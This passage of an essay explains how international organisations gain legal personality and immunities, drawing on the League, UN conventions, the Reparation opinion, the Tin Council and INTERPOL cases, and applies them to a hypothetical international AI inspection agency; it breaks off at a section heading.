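# Legal personality, privileges and immunities for international AI governance bodies

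## Why states give international bodies a legal status of their own

An international organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, with organs that make decisions in its own name. The United Nations, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund are examples. By one common count there were about 60 such bodies in 1940 and about 350 in 1980. They have no territory, so each keeps its offices in a country whose police, courts and tax collectors would ordinarily have authority over it, and many send staff to work in other countries too. States therefore recognise each organisation as a legal person and promise to keep their own officials away from some of its property, records and staff.

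States have not always thought a separate legal status necessary. The telegraph and postal unions of the nineteenth century had no immunities. Brower (2001), in *International Immunities*, attributes this to their subject matter, which was not political, and says the members were content to let the host state's civil servants run the office. States treated bodies with political functions differently. In 1865 the states behind the European Commission of the Danube, which managed navigation on the lower river, declared its works and staff neutral, probably so that armies would spare them in a war. In 1878 the Treaty of Berlin gave the Commission "complete independence of the territorial authorities". Pajuste, in *The Evolution of the Concept of Immunity of International Organisations*, traces the later law of immunity to this unusual use of neutrality. An AI body that only published technical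 standards might still be treated like a postal union, but one that inspected companies could not be.

### The Agency

A hypothetical AI inspectorate, the Agency, has its seat in state H. It inspects a data centre in state M, where a company trains large AI models, and it employs a national of state N as an inspector. Its servers hold the company's secrets, such as details of how a model works, and the results of the Agency's own tests.

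Without protection, the Agency would have the same legal position in H as any other foreign employer. Police there could search its offices and copy the test results. A court could freeze its bank account or order it to hand the company's secrets to a rival in a lawsuit, and the treasury could tax its income. M could refuse the inspectors visas, seize their laptops at the border, or let the company obtain an injunction against the visit. If the Agency then reported that a model was dangerous, the company could sue both the Agency and the individual inspectors for damages in M's courts. Even while its national was working abroad as an inspector, N could call that person up for military service, tax the salary, or prosecute the inspector for revealing something N regards as secret. None of this requires bad faith, because a tax official in H or a judge in M who treated the Agency like anyone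 else would be applying the law.

States have a standard answer to most items on that list. In November 1947 the UN General Assembly approved a convention for the UN's specialised agencies, which are bodies with their own members and budgets, such as the World Health Organization. Its parties promise not to search an agency's premises, censor its correspondence, levy direct taxes on it or restrict its movement of money. The convention also covers the postal union, which once had none of these protections. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), a reprint with a short introduction, counts 91 signatory countries by the end of 1982 and notes that drafters regularly use the text as a model for new organisations.

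### Personality, capacity, privileges and immunities

Lawyers often use "status" for four ideas without distinguishing them. Three of them appear in a single sentence from 1926, when Switzerland settled the legal position in Geneva of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The Swiss government recognised that the League had "international personality and legal capacity", and that in principle nobody could sue it in a Swiss court without its express consent. According to Pajuste, this was the first explicit grant of immunity to the League itself; earlier texts had protected only its officials.

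International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. An international AI agency with this capacity can sign an inspection treaty with a member state and bring a claim in its own name if that state breaks the treaty. Otherwise, its members have to sign and claim on its behalf, which requires them to agree to act together against a fellow member.

Domestic legal capacity is the power to contract, own property and sue under the law of a particular state. The Agency needs it in H to sign a lease and in M to hire an interpreter. A charity registered in H has full capacity there without having international personality. An organisation can also have international personality but lack domestic capacity in M, where a bank clerk may find no such entity in the national register.

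A privilege is an exemption from a rule that would otherwise apply, such as a tax or a visa requirement.

An immunity removes the means of enforcing a duty but not the duty itself. If the Agency stops paying rent, it still owes the money, but if it has immunity from suit the landlord cannot get a judgment in H's courts. Immunity from execution also protects assets from being seized to satisfy a judgment. Under the 1947 convention, an agency that agrees to go to court does not thereby agree to the seizure of its property. Distinguishing privileges from immunities is useful for the Agency because H's treasury bears the loss when H gives up a tax, while the landlord bears it when H grants immunity from suit. Not every writer makes this distinction, and Brower cites an earlier study by Peter Bekker for the view that nobody can.

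### Why officials are not diplomats

The drafters of the League of Nations Covenant borrowed the rules of diplomacy, which were familiar and ready to use, and gave League officials "diplomatic privileges and immunities". Pajuste finds no record of why they chose this and apparently no discussion of it in the commission that drafted the Covenant.

The rules protecting diplomats were a poor fit for international bodies, mainly because they rely on reciprocity. A state that arrests a foreign ambassador risks the arrest of its own, so each government keeps the rules partly to protect its people abroad. An international AI agency has no territory or police. If a state detains one of its inspectors, the agency can protest or ask its members to act, but it can't detain that state's diplomats in return.

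Wilfred Jenks, whose 1961 treatise Pajuste quotes, pointed to two further differences between diplomats and international officials. First, a diplomat who is immune from the local courts remains answerable to the courts at home. An international official has no sending state, so either the organisation must lift the immunity or some international procedure must replace the missing court. Second, an international official may need protection from the government of their own country more than from any other, whereas a diplomat is that government's agent and needs no protection from it.

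Switzerland and the League disagreed on this last point. Switzerland argued that diplomatic immunity cannot exist between a person and that person's own state, so it owed no such immunity to the League's Swiss staff. The League's Secretariat replied that the immunities existed to protect its officials from improper pressure by any member. The director of the International Labour Office, the secretariat of a sister organisation in Geneva, told its members in 1926 that immunities belong "not to the individual but to the office which he fills". A compromise that year gave Swiss officials only immunity for their official acts and exemption from cantonal and municipal direct taxes on their salaries. In the Agency's case, the diplomatic rule would leave the inspector from N unprotected against N, the state with the most ways to put pressure on that inspector.

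Diplomatic status was also too generous. The League had some 658 officials in 1930, and about a third were in a category that gave non-Swiss staff complete immunity from the Swiss courts, even in private disputes. Host governments had trouble explaining so large a privileged group to their citizens. When states wrote the UN Charter in 1945, the committee on legal problems struck out the word "diplomatic" and replaced it with a different test. But under the 1947 convention, the head of each specialised agency still has the privileges of a diplomatic envoy.

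### Functional necessity

Two short articles of the United Nations Charter set out the new test. Article 104 gives the UN, in each member's territory, "such legal capacity as may be necessary for the exercise of its functions". Article 105 gives it "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes", and gives its officials and its members' representatives the privileges and immunities they need to do their work independently. Neither article lists specific powers or privileges, but under Article 105 the General Assembly may make recommendations or propose treaties to settle the details of privileges and immunities.

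Under the principle lawyers call functional necessity, an organisation is given the protection its tasks require, but no more. The commission that prepared the UN's first session advised asking only for what was "really necessary", arguing that excess would harm the organisation as well as the states. In 1946 the General Assembly added that the specialised agencies should generally have no more protection than the UN itself, and that each should have what its particular functions required. By that logic, a treaty for the Agency should start from what the Agency needs for inspection, testing and keeping secrets, rather than from another body's privileges.

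Four concerns lie behind the principle, the oldest of which is independence from the host state. In 1945 the International Labour Organization's governing body received a note stating that international institutions need protection against "control or interference by any one government" in their work. Equality among members is the same concern from the other members' point of view. As Pajuste observes, the host would otherwise have more influence over the organisation than any other member, and the others would not accept that.

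The third reason is to protect the money that members contribute. One stated aim of a Canadian proposal of November 1945, part of the United Nations drafting history, was to avoid financial burdens on "the funds contributed to the Organization by the Members". Suppose fifty states each pay the Agency 2 million dollars a year, and H takes a fifth of the total in tax. H collects 20 million dollars, ten times what it paid in, and the other forty-nine members have in effect made a grant to its treasury.

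The remaining concern is that one member's judges would decide policy for all members. If the company in M could challenge the Agency's findings in M's courts, a judge there would have to rule on what counts as an adequate test of an AI model. A court in H might then rule differently. Brower argues that giving national courts wider jurisdiction could endanger organisations' ability to carry out their duties in the areas where governments disagree most, such as security and human rights.

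Some of these concerns justify narrower protection than others. The argument about common funds justifies a tax exemption but has little bearing on a claim by a pedestrian whom the Agency's driver runs over. The argument about courts is strong for a dispute over a test result but weak for one over an unpaid cleaning bill. Yet most treaties on the subject make no such distinctions and bar every national court from judging the organisation unless it consents.

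### Who decides what is necessary

The standing objection to functional necessity is that the people who benefit from it largely decide what it requires. Under the 1947 convention, an agency has a duty to lift an official's immunity where, "in its opinion", the immunity would impede justice and can be lifted without harm to the agency's interests. The agency also keeps its own immunity from suit until it gives it up. Brower, who defends the system, accepts that the treaties give international officials the primary authority over such decisions.

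Critics add that most organisations could do their work without immunity and that having it makes them careless. They point out that states had absolute immunity in foreign courts until the late nineteenth century, but by the middle of the twentieth had lost it for non-governmental activities such as trade. Michael Singer argued in 1995 that if states can function with restricted immunity, national courts should require organisations to do the same. Brower replies that organisations already have a legal duty to rely on immunity as little as possible and to offer claimants some other route, so national courts would add cost without much accountability. Brower is not a detached observer, because the article relies on a 1999 case before the International Court of Justice in which Brower appeared as advocate for Costa Rica. Whether the other routes work is also a question of fact, and there is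 a separate record of how access to court has worked.

Another reply is that the members write the terms. If states think an organisation has too much protection, they can grant less, and no state has to join a convention it dislikes. The United Nations account of the drafting of the 1947 convention supports this only in part. The UN Secretariat prepared the first draft, and representatives of the agencies that stood to benefit amended it at a meeting in July 1947. A sub-committee of eleven states then took over, and the text it sent to the General Assembly was in some respects narrower than the UN's own convention. States also kept a remedy for abuse. A state that suspects abuse must first consult the agency. If that fails, the question goes to the International Court of Justice, and if the Court finds abuse, the state may withhold the privilege.

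So the members have real control when they draft the treaty and again when something has gone badly wrong. In between, the organisation mostly decides for itself what it needs. The reply also addresses only the states' concerns. The company in M and the landlord in H take no part in the negotiation, although they are the ones who face the immunity in practice.

### Why the question is live

States have begun to found AI bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called on governments to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, in closing a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's elements in full, including common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight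 of advanced AI models". Guterres wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is ambitious, and the work will fall to his successor because he leaves office at the end of December.

The list does not name a body to do the evaluating. The next day, Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council that the world trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because it held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). National regulators do most of that work in aviation and medicine, though each field also has a UN agency that the 1947 convention protects by name. Nuclear energy has an international inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which signed its headquarters agreement with Austria on 11 December 1957.

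## How an organisation becomes a legal person

States can found an international organisation with one treaty, but that treaty does not make it a legal person in every legal system where it will work. The organisation acquires international legal personality and domestic legal capacity separately. In the 1980s, the International Tin Council's personality in international law was undisputed, but English judges held that it had legal personality in English law only because of a British government order.

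### The killing of Count Bernadotte

On 17 September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, and Colonel André Sérot, a French officer serving as a UN observer. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which controlled that part of the city and had not yet joined the UN. It was unclear whether an organisation could claim compensation, because the traditional rule left such claims to the victims' own states.

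In December the General Assembly put two questions to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The first was whether the UN can bring an international claim against a state responsible for an injury to a UN agent on duty, both for its own losses and for those of the victim or the victim's family. The second was how, if the UN can claim for the victim, this fits with the right of the victim's own country to do the same. The court answered on 11 April 1949 in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

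In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the International Court of Justice defined bringing a claim as using the methods customary between states, such as protest, a request for an enquiry, negotiation and, where the law allows it, submission to a tribunal. To bring a claim in its own right, the UN had to be an international person, but no clause of the Charter makes it one. Article 104 covers only its legal capacity within members' territory.

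The International Court of Justice inferred the UN's legal personality from what its members had set up. The Charter created organs for the UN and gave it special tasks. It required members to assist the UN and carry out the Security Council's decisions, and it gave the UN legal capacity and immunities in each member's territory. Practice supported the same conclusion. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities created rights and duties between the UN and each state that joined the convention, and the Court found it hard to see how such a treaty could work unless both sides were international persons. The Court also reasoned that only "a large measure of international personality" could explain what the UN was already doing, and that the UN could not carry out its founders' intentions without it.

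The Court held that legal personality did not make the UN a state, let alone a "super-State". A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, but an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The Court therefore had to justify the UN's right to bring claims separately. It reasoned that the UN could not do its work if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together on each claim. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses.

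The UN's power to claim on the victim's behalf was harder to justify, because the Charter does not mention it. Eleven judges held that the power followed by necessary implication from the UN's tasks. The UN sends people to dangerous places, and an agent who must rely on a national government for protection is less independent of that government. The majority even allowed a claim against the agent's own state, because the UN would be enforcing a duty owed to itself, regardless of the agent's nationality. It also read "agent" broadly, to include unpaid and temporary helpers. On this reasoning, the Agency could claim against N for injuring its inspector, even though the inspector is N's national, provided N had first accepted a duty to protect the Agency's staff.

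Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov*, accepted that the UN could recover its own expenses, such as medical and funeral costs. But he considered a right to claim for victims to be a new rule that only states could make, by a general convention or by agreement in each case.

No tribunal had to choose between these views, because Israel paid. By June 1950 it had become a UN member, and it sent $54,628 for the UN's losses over Bernadotte "without admitting the validity of all the legal contentions", in the words of the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950). Bernadotte's widow had decided not to claim. For Sérot, JTA's *Israel Pays Reparations to U.N. in Death of French Observer* lists payments of $25,000 that the UN had already paid to his widow, $233 for the funeral, and $575 that the UN had claimed on behalf of his 89-year-old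 father. The claim for the father was the kind that four judges thought the UN had no right to bring.

### States that never joined

Members had at least agreed to the Charter. For non-members, the Court gave a one-sentence reason and cited no earlier case. It said that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality", meaning one that did not depend on recognition by each state.

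A non-member therefore can't defeat a claim by denying that the UN exists in law. The Court did not decide whether a non-member owes the UN any legal duties. The question put to the judges assumed that the state was responsible, and they declined to say how that responsibility might arise. Krylov said that non-members had to accept the UN's existence as "an objective fact", but owed it legal duties only if they had made a special agreement with it.

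Officials still plan for an organisation's immunities to apply only in its member states. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, has drawn up a statute for a centre to advise governments in disputes with foreign investors. UNCITRAL's *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (2025) explains that the centre's immunities would apply only in its members' territory. The centre would need a separate agreement with a non-member state before sending staff to work there.

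### Where personality comes from

Some later founders expressly gave their organisation international legal personality. The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, provides that "The Court shall have international legal personality." The UNCITRAL statute uses almost the same words: "The Advisory Centre shall have full international legal personality." Both texts then deal with legal capacity in a separate sentence, so a judge can tell which kind of status the founders meant.

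On one view, such clauses are the source of personality. An organisation is a legal person because its founders intended it to be, whether they wrote this down or only implied it. This view suits a legal system based on consent, and the 1949 judges looked for the founders' intentions. But by the same logic, a state that never consented may treat the organisation as only its members acting together.

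Finn Seyersted, a Norwegian jurist, argued that legal personality follows from facts. In his view, a body set up by states is an international person, whatever its treaty provides, if its organs take decisions in its own name and outside the control of any one member. The 1949 opinion also gives this view some support, since the Court relied on what the UN was in fact doing. But nobody certifies that a body meets these criteria, so a hostile state can always dispute that it does.

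Jan Klabbers, a specialist in the law of international organisations, prefers a presumption of personality. Once a body acts like an international person, for example by making treaties, others should treat it as one until somebody shows that it is not. Foreign ministries behave in much this way, but the presumption only settles who bears the burden of proof, not where personality comes from.

These views give different answers for a small AI body. Suppose twelve states set up the Agency, while P, a country whose companies train many of the largest AI models, stays out and refuses to recognise it. If personality comes from the founders' will, a clause expressly granting it binds the twelve, but P may treat a letter from the Agency as a letter from twelve governments. On Seyersted's view, P is wrong as long as the Agency has a working secretariat and takes its own decisions, because the number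 of members is not a criterion. Under the presumption, P could not rely on its dislike of the Agency and would need evidence against the Agency's personality, perhaps that one member actually runs it.

P's best argument comes from the 1949 opinion. The Court relied on fifty states that made up most of the world, whereas twelve states are about 6 per cent of the UN's present membership. The Court did not decide whether a smaller group has the power to create an objective person.

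In practice, an organisation with few members can deal with other states as a legal person even if a powerful state refuses to recognise it. The European Economic Community began with six members in 1958 and made treaties with many other states over the next thirty years, although the Soviet Union did not open official relations with it until 1988. The Soviet refusal prevented formal dealings with Moscow but did not affect the Community's status elsewhere. A refusal by P would probably have a similar effect on the Agency. The loss would be more serious for an inspectorate than for a trading bloc, because many of the models the Agency most needs to examine would be in P.

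### The Tin Council in the English courts

The International Tin Council was an organisation through which 23 states and the European Economic Community tried to keep the price of tin stable. It was based in London and bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high, using bank loans and trading with brokers on the London Metal Exchange. On 24 October 1985 it announced that it could not meet its obligations. One broker, J. H. Rayner, later won an arbitration award of about £16 million against the Council, which did not pay. Since the Council had no money and was immune from most lawsuits, the creditors sued its members.

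The International Tin Council's creditors lost their claims against its member states at every level. The last ruling was *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. The result depended on how the Council had become a person in English law. The tin treaty provided that it should have "legal personality", and its headquarters agreement with the United Kingdom repeated the clause. Neither text was part of English law, because in the United Kingdom the government makes treaties but only Parliament can change the law. The Council got its legal status from a 1972 order, made under an Act of Parliament, that gave it "the legal capacities of a body corporate".

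The creditors argued that because the order gave the Council capacities but did not incorporate it, it was only a group of members in English law, who traded under a collective name and owed its debts. Lord Templeman and Lord Oliver replied that someone must hold the capacities. A trading name can't own land, and nobody needs legislation to trade under one. The order had therefore created a person separate from the members. Lord Oliver added that as a matter of English law the Council "owes its existence to the Order in Council", whatever its position in international law.

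### A fund that Britain had not joined

That ruling left a problem for organisations to which the United Kingdom did not belong. Their treaties could not create a person in English law, and often no British order covered them either. One such organisation was the Arab Monetary Fund, which 20 Arab states and Palestine founded in 1976 with its seat in Abu Dhabi. It sued its former director-general, Jawad Hashim, in London over the alleged theft of about $50 million, and also sued banks that it accused of helping to launder the money. The defendants argued that the Fund had no capacity to sue. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one, although the majority thought the outcome so unsatisfactory that they invited Parliament to change the law.

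In *Arab Monetary Fund (Appellants) v. Hashim and Others* (1991), the House of Lords reversed this decision by four to one. Lord Templeman relied on the law of the United Arab Emirates rather than on the treaty. A UAE decree, published with the Fund's articles attached, had made the Fund a corporate body there, and English courts had recognised foreign corporations since at least 1728, when the Dutch West India Company won a case in London. The banks objected that every founding state had given the Fund personality, so there might be 21 Funds and no way to tell which one had lost the money. Lord Templeman replied that there was one Fund, with one head office and one board.

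This is a strange way to describe an organisation of 21 members. Lord Lowry, who dissented, thought the decree had only recognised an international organisation, not created an Emirati corporation. Even Mr Justice Hoffmann, who had ruled for the Fund at first instance, initially did not favour this reasoning, because the Fund was not an Abu Dhabi entity. The reasoning also makes an organisation's existence abroad depend on national legislation, which the state could presumably repeal. Lord Templeman required legislation by "at least one foreign state", so an organisation would be safer if several members had passed it.

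The practical case for the result was strong. In mid-1989 the Fund had more than $235 million on deposit in London, and the money had to belong to someone. The Foreign Office had already written in 1978 that it would acknowledge such a body if it had personality under the law of a member or of the state where it had its seat. The United States, although not a party to the tin treaty, had likewise treated the Tin Council as a corporate body.

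As Lord Templeman pointed out, some countries need no decree. If a country's constitution makes ratified treaties part of national law, ratification can itself create the legal person.

### Treaties, claims and property

The Agency itself would be the party to its headquarters agreement with H and its inspection agreement with M, so both agreements would remain in force when states join or leave.

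The 1949 judges gave two examples of the UN's own losses that it might recover: compensation it had reasonably paid to an injured agent, and the cost of replacing someone who died or became disabled on a distant mission. If M broke its agreement by seizing the inspectors' equipment, the Agency could ask M to pay for new equipment and a second visit.

Ownership matters for a body that holds secrets. The servers and test results in H belong to the Agency, so a member that leaves has no share in them unless the founding treaty gives it one. A company that has won a judgment against a member state also cannot collect from the Agency's funds.

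### Who pays when the money runs out

An organisation with separate personality also has its own debts, which its members do not automatically owe, and this is why the tin creditors lost. In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the Court of Appeal classed the Council's contracts as commercial and held that member states would have had no immunity if the creditors had shown them to be liable. The creditors could not show this because the members had not signed the contracts, and in English law only the parties to a contract owe anything under it.

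The banks argued instead that, under international law, states which set up an organisation are liable for its debts unless the founding treaty clearly excludes this. Lord Templeman saw no plausible evidence of such a rule and held that English courts could not enforce it anyway. The rule would also have burdened members unevenly, because every creditor would have collected in full from the United Kingdom, the only member against which an English judgment was fully effective, and left the British government to seek contributions from the rest. This matters to any state considering hosting the Agency, because creditors would probably turn to the host first if the law ever changed.

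The judges disagreed about whether the result was fair. Lord Templeman said that anyone who deals with a corporation without asking for guarantees or security does so at their own risk. Lord Griffiths agreed on the law but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". When Parliament debated the first statute on international organisations in 1944, a minister had called it "inconceivable" that a British contractor would be left without redress. Lord Griffiths thought the obvious solution was for the members to pay in proportion to their contributions to the tin stock, but that only diplomacy could bring this about. In 1990 the members agreed to a settlement and paid part of the debt.

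The drafting is partly to blame. The first tin treaty gave the Council no power to borrow. The second, concluded in 1960, let it borrow but provided that certain loans would not bind a member without its consent, so the Council could take on debts that nobody else had promised to pay.

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), a set of articles by the UN's expert body for developing international law, applies the same separation to breaches of international law. An organisation with international personality is responsible for its own wrongful acts, and membership alone does not make a state responsible for them. A member becomes responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, the articles presume that the member's responsibility is secondary to the organisation's.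 A member is also responsible for its own part if it knowingly helps with the wrongful act, directs it, or uses the organisation to evade one of its own obligations. Members must also take whatever steps the organisation's rules require so that it can pay.

The General Assembly took note of these articles in December 2011 and annexed them to a resolution, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, an article by a lawyer in the Commission's secretariat. They are not a treaty. Even if they were, they would have done little to help the tin brokers, because an unpaid debt under an English contract is not in itself a breach of international law.

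The Agency's largest possible debt would probably come from a security breach rather than from commercial dealings. If attackers copied a company's model from the Agency's servers, the company could lose many times the Agency's annual budget. The Arab Monetary Fund's treaty limits its members' responsibility for the Fund's debts, and the Agency's founders will probably want a similar clause. Unless they add insurance or a guaranteed fund, the company in M will bear most of such a loss, so it has good reason to ask who would cover it before letting the inspectors in.

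### The Agency in a member state and outside

Suppose a state, M, ratifies the Agency's treaty, which expressly gives the Agency international legal personality. That settles the Agency's status in international law between the two of them. Whether M's courts treat the Agency as a legal person depends on M's constitution. If ratified treaties are law in M, the Agency can probably make contracts there, such as hiring an interpreter, and bring lawsuits from the day the treaty takes effect for M. If M follows the British system, it must first pass a statute or make an order, which would normally cover immunities too.

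Delay would be risky for the members as well as for the Agency. Lord Templeman accepted that, without the 1972 order, English courts might have treated the Tin Council as an unincorporated association. In that case, the interpreter's lawyer could try to argue that the member states owed the fee. M would also breach the treaty, and the Agency could bring an international claim against it, but getting a bank account that way would be slow.

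In P, which has not joined, the Agency would have to rely on the law of H. If H has made it a corporate body, a court in P that followed the Hashim reasoning would let it sue and own property, because P recognises H even though it does not recognise the Agency. P's legislature could close this route at any time. Until then, the Agency would have only the position of a foreign company, which P's police may search and P's treasury may tax. To get more, it would need an agreement with P, and by signing one P would concede that the Agency can make treaties. Without an agreement, the Agency's inspectors could enter P only on whatever visas P chose to give them, and the company they came to inspect could refuse to let them in.

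## How member states and the host grant immunities

Legal personality lets the Agency sign a lease in H, but it does not exempt the Agency from tax in M. M has to promise an exemption and then make its officials honour it. States usually do this through four instruments. The founding treaty sets out protection in general terms. A general immunities agreement gives the details for all members, and a headquarters agreement adds what the host must provide. National legislation then makes these commitments binding on courts and officials. Different people are responsible for each instrument and often act years apart, so an organisation can have full protection in one member state and hardly any in another.

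### The clause in the founding treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, receives its immunities in the usual way. Article XV of its founding treaty, the Statute, grants it the legal capacity, privileges and immunities it needs for its functions in each member's territory. The same article leaves the details to "a separate agreement or agreements" between the IAEA and its members. The preamble to the later *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, published in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975), cites this provision.

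Every state accepts such a clause by joining, so it covers the whole membership, but it settles little. A customs officer in M cannot tell from a clause about what is necessary whether the inspectors' equipment is duty-free, and M's finance ministry may believe in good faith that an exemption is not necessary.

Founders can set out a body's immunities in the founding treaty itself, as the International Monetary Fund's founders did in 1944. Article IX of the Fund's Articles of Agreement gives it immunity from judicial process and from seizure of its assets, and exempts it from taxes and exchange controls. Katzenberg and Kuthiala (2026), in *Innovations in Multilateralism*, point out that this made the immunity binding on all the Fund's members. The United States must therefore grant the Fund these protections even though it never joined the 1947 convention on the specialised agencies.

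In 1947, the UN General Assembly asked new agencies to leave detailed immunity provisions out of their founding texts and to rely on the new convention instead. Secretary-General Trygve Lie explained why in a letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Status of the Organization in the Territory of Members* (1947), to the conference that was drafting a charter for a world trade body. The immunity provisions in existing agencies' founding texts were "frequently dissimilar", which had made them hard to unify.

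Putting the details in a separate treaty made sense for the UN, which wanted one set of rules for a growing number of agencies. But each member then had to ratify that treaty before the details applied to it. A trade body can function with a few ratifications missing, but an AI inspectorate could be hampered if the state with the most data centres has not ratified.

### The UN conventions of 1946 and 1947

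The General Assembly approved the convention on the UN's own privileges and immunities on 13 February 1946. It took effect that September, when the United Kingdom became the first state to join. The UN's list of parties (*Convention sur les privilèges et immunités des Nations Unies*) now has 162 states, compared with 193 UN members. The United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, joined only in 1970, and Switzerland, which hosts its European office, only in 2012. Until they joined, the UN relied on separate arrangements with the two governments.

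The specialised agencies were harder to draft for because their work differs so much. A bank that sells bonds must let investors sue it to attract buyers, while a postal union has no such need. The 1947 convention therefore sets standard clauses for all the agencies and gives each one an annex that can change them. The Universal Postal Union's annex changes nothing. The World Bank's annex replaces immunity from suit with a rule that people may sue the Bank in a member state where it has an office, has appointed an agent to receive lawsuits, or has issued or guaranteed securities. Its members may not sue it, and its assets are safe from seizure only until a court gives final judgment. Several other annexes, including the World Health Organization's, extend protection to experts on mission.

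To benefit from the convention, an agency must send the UN its final annex and accept the standard clauses. A state must also join the convention and name that agency as one to which it will apply the convention, either when it joins or in a later notification. A state that names only the World Health Organization has no obligations under the convention to the Universal Postal Union.

The United Nations' official status list for the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* shows 131 parties. Neither the United States nor Canada, where the International Civil Aviation Organization has its seat, is a party. Few agencies have as many as 131 states applying the convention to them. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers patent and copyright treaties, has more than 190 members, but the United Nations' *Annex XV* lists 58 states that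 apply the convention to it.

WIPO's annex dates from 1977. The Netherlands, the first state to join the convention, applied it to WIPO only in January 2022. China joined the convention in 1979 and added WIPO in 2021, while India, a party since 1949, has not added it. Adding an agency takes only a written notification, and it is more likely that the ministries had no reason to send one than that all three governments objected to WIPO.

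The Agency could use the 1947 convention only if it became a specialised agency, which would require an agreement with the UN. Like WIPO when it started, it would then have its own annex to the convention, but no state would yet have agreed to apply the convention to it.

### The nuclear agency and IRENA

The IAEA reports to the UN but is not one of its specialised agencies, so it needed its own general immunities agreement. Its Board of Governors approved one on 1 July 1959, almost two years after the Statute took effect. The agreement applies to each member from the day it deposits its acceptance. Finland was the first to accept, in July 1960. Five years after the Board's approval, 19 states had accepted, including Yugoslavia.

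States have continued to accept the agreement since. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) lists 100 parties, including Saudi Arabia, which joined in 2024, and Burkina Faso, which joined in March 2025. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) lists 182 member states in November 2026. About 80 members have therefore accepted the general clause in Article XV but not the treaty that explains it.

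That group includes the United States, France, Israel and the host state, Austria. Austria's absence matters little because its headquarters agreement covers the same privileges and immunities. In the United States, the IAEA has relied on a presidential order since 1957. IAEA inspectors are also less exposed than these numbers suggest, because the inspection agreements protect them directly.

The Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), based in Abu Dhabi, took effect in July 2010 and also left immunities to a separate agreement. The members' Assembly asked for a draft at its first session, and a committee soon settled everything except the clause on which language versions would be authentic. According to IRENA's *Draft Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2012), France, Germany, Spain and the United Arab Emirates then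 prepared versions in their own languages while the Council waited to see which would be ready.

IRENA's Assembly approved the *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2013) on 13 January 2013, according to the agreement's preamble. The Statute had taken effect two and a half years earlier, and members still had to ratify the agreement. Many of its clauses closely follow the 1947 convention, so the drafters had little new text to write. The last issue that delayed them was unrelated to immunity.

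### INTERPOL's reliance on its hosts

INTERPOL, through which national police forces exchange information and arrest requests, had no general agreement on immunities for most of its history. Katzenberg and Kuthiala, lawyers at INTERPOL, write that it relied mainly on protection from its hosts, Austria until 1946 and France afterwards. Elsewhere its officials depended on "ad hoc assurances or diplomatic goodwill". INTERPOL also negotiated treaties with individual states, and the UK government (2023) published one of them.

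This left INTERPOL open to lawsuits as its work spread, and people have sued in several countries over Red Notices, the alerts by which one state asks others to find and provisionally arrest someone. Katzenberg and Kuthiala argue that, without immunity, such lawsuits could be used to pressure staff. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but the legal point is correct, because a headquarters agreement with France does not bind courts in other countries, such as Chile.

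In November 2025, INTERPOL's General Assembly adopted a general agreement on privileges and immunities in Marrakech. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints the English text in *Algemene Overeenkomst betreffende de privileges en immuniteiten van de Internationale Politie Organisatie* (2026). The agreement takes effect thirty days after the fifth ratification and binds each later state thirty days after that state ratifies. The Assembly's resolution, quoted in Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly, INTERPOL Releases Four Approved Resolutions*, calls on members "to consider signing and ratifying" the agreement as a priority.

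Eleven states signed the agreement at the meeting (INTERPOL, *Privileges and Immunities*), including Austria, the former host, but not France. Andorra signed in May 2026. Alto's *Andorra Joins Interpol Agreement Granting Legal Protections and Independence* (2026) describes this as joining, although a signature alone does not make a state a party. That month, the Dutch government's treaty database showed no ratifications (Verdragenbank, *General Agreement on the privileges and immunities*). Serbia has gone further than most states, with a 2026 law to ratify the agreement (National Assembly of Serbia, *Закон о потврђивању Општег споразума о привилегијама и имунитетима*).

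INTERPOL does not yet have uniform safeguards across its 196 members, although Katzenberg and Kuthiala describe the agreement as "offering uniform safeguards across its membership". That is the agreement's aim, and the IAEA's experience suggests that achieving it could take decades.

*The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Grossman and Magri, 2026) argues that states should reject the agreement because it would help autocratic governments persecute people who have fled abroad. This concern has a basis in the text. The courts of every ratifying state would normally have to turn away claims against INTERPOL, so a person who wanted to contest its handling of their data would have to go to INTERPOL's own Commission for the Control of Files. States that shelter many refugees may hesitate to ratify for that reason. An AI inspectorate could face similar resistance from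 states whose companies have no other way to challenge its findings.

### What the host adds

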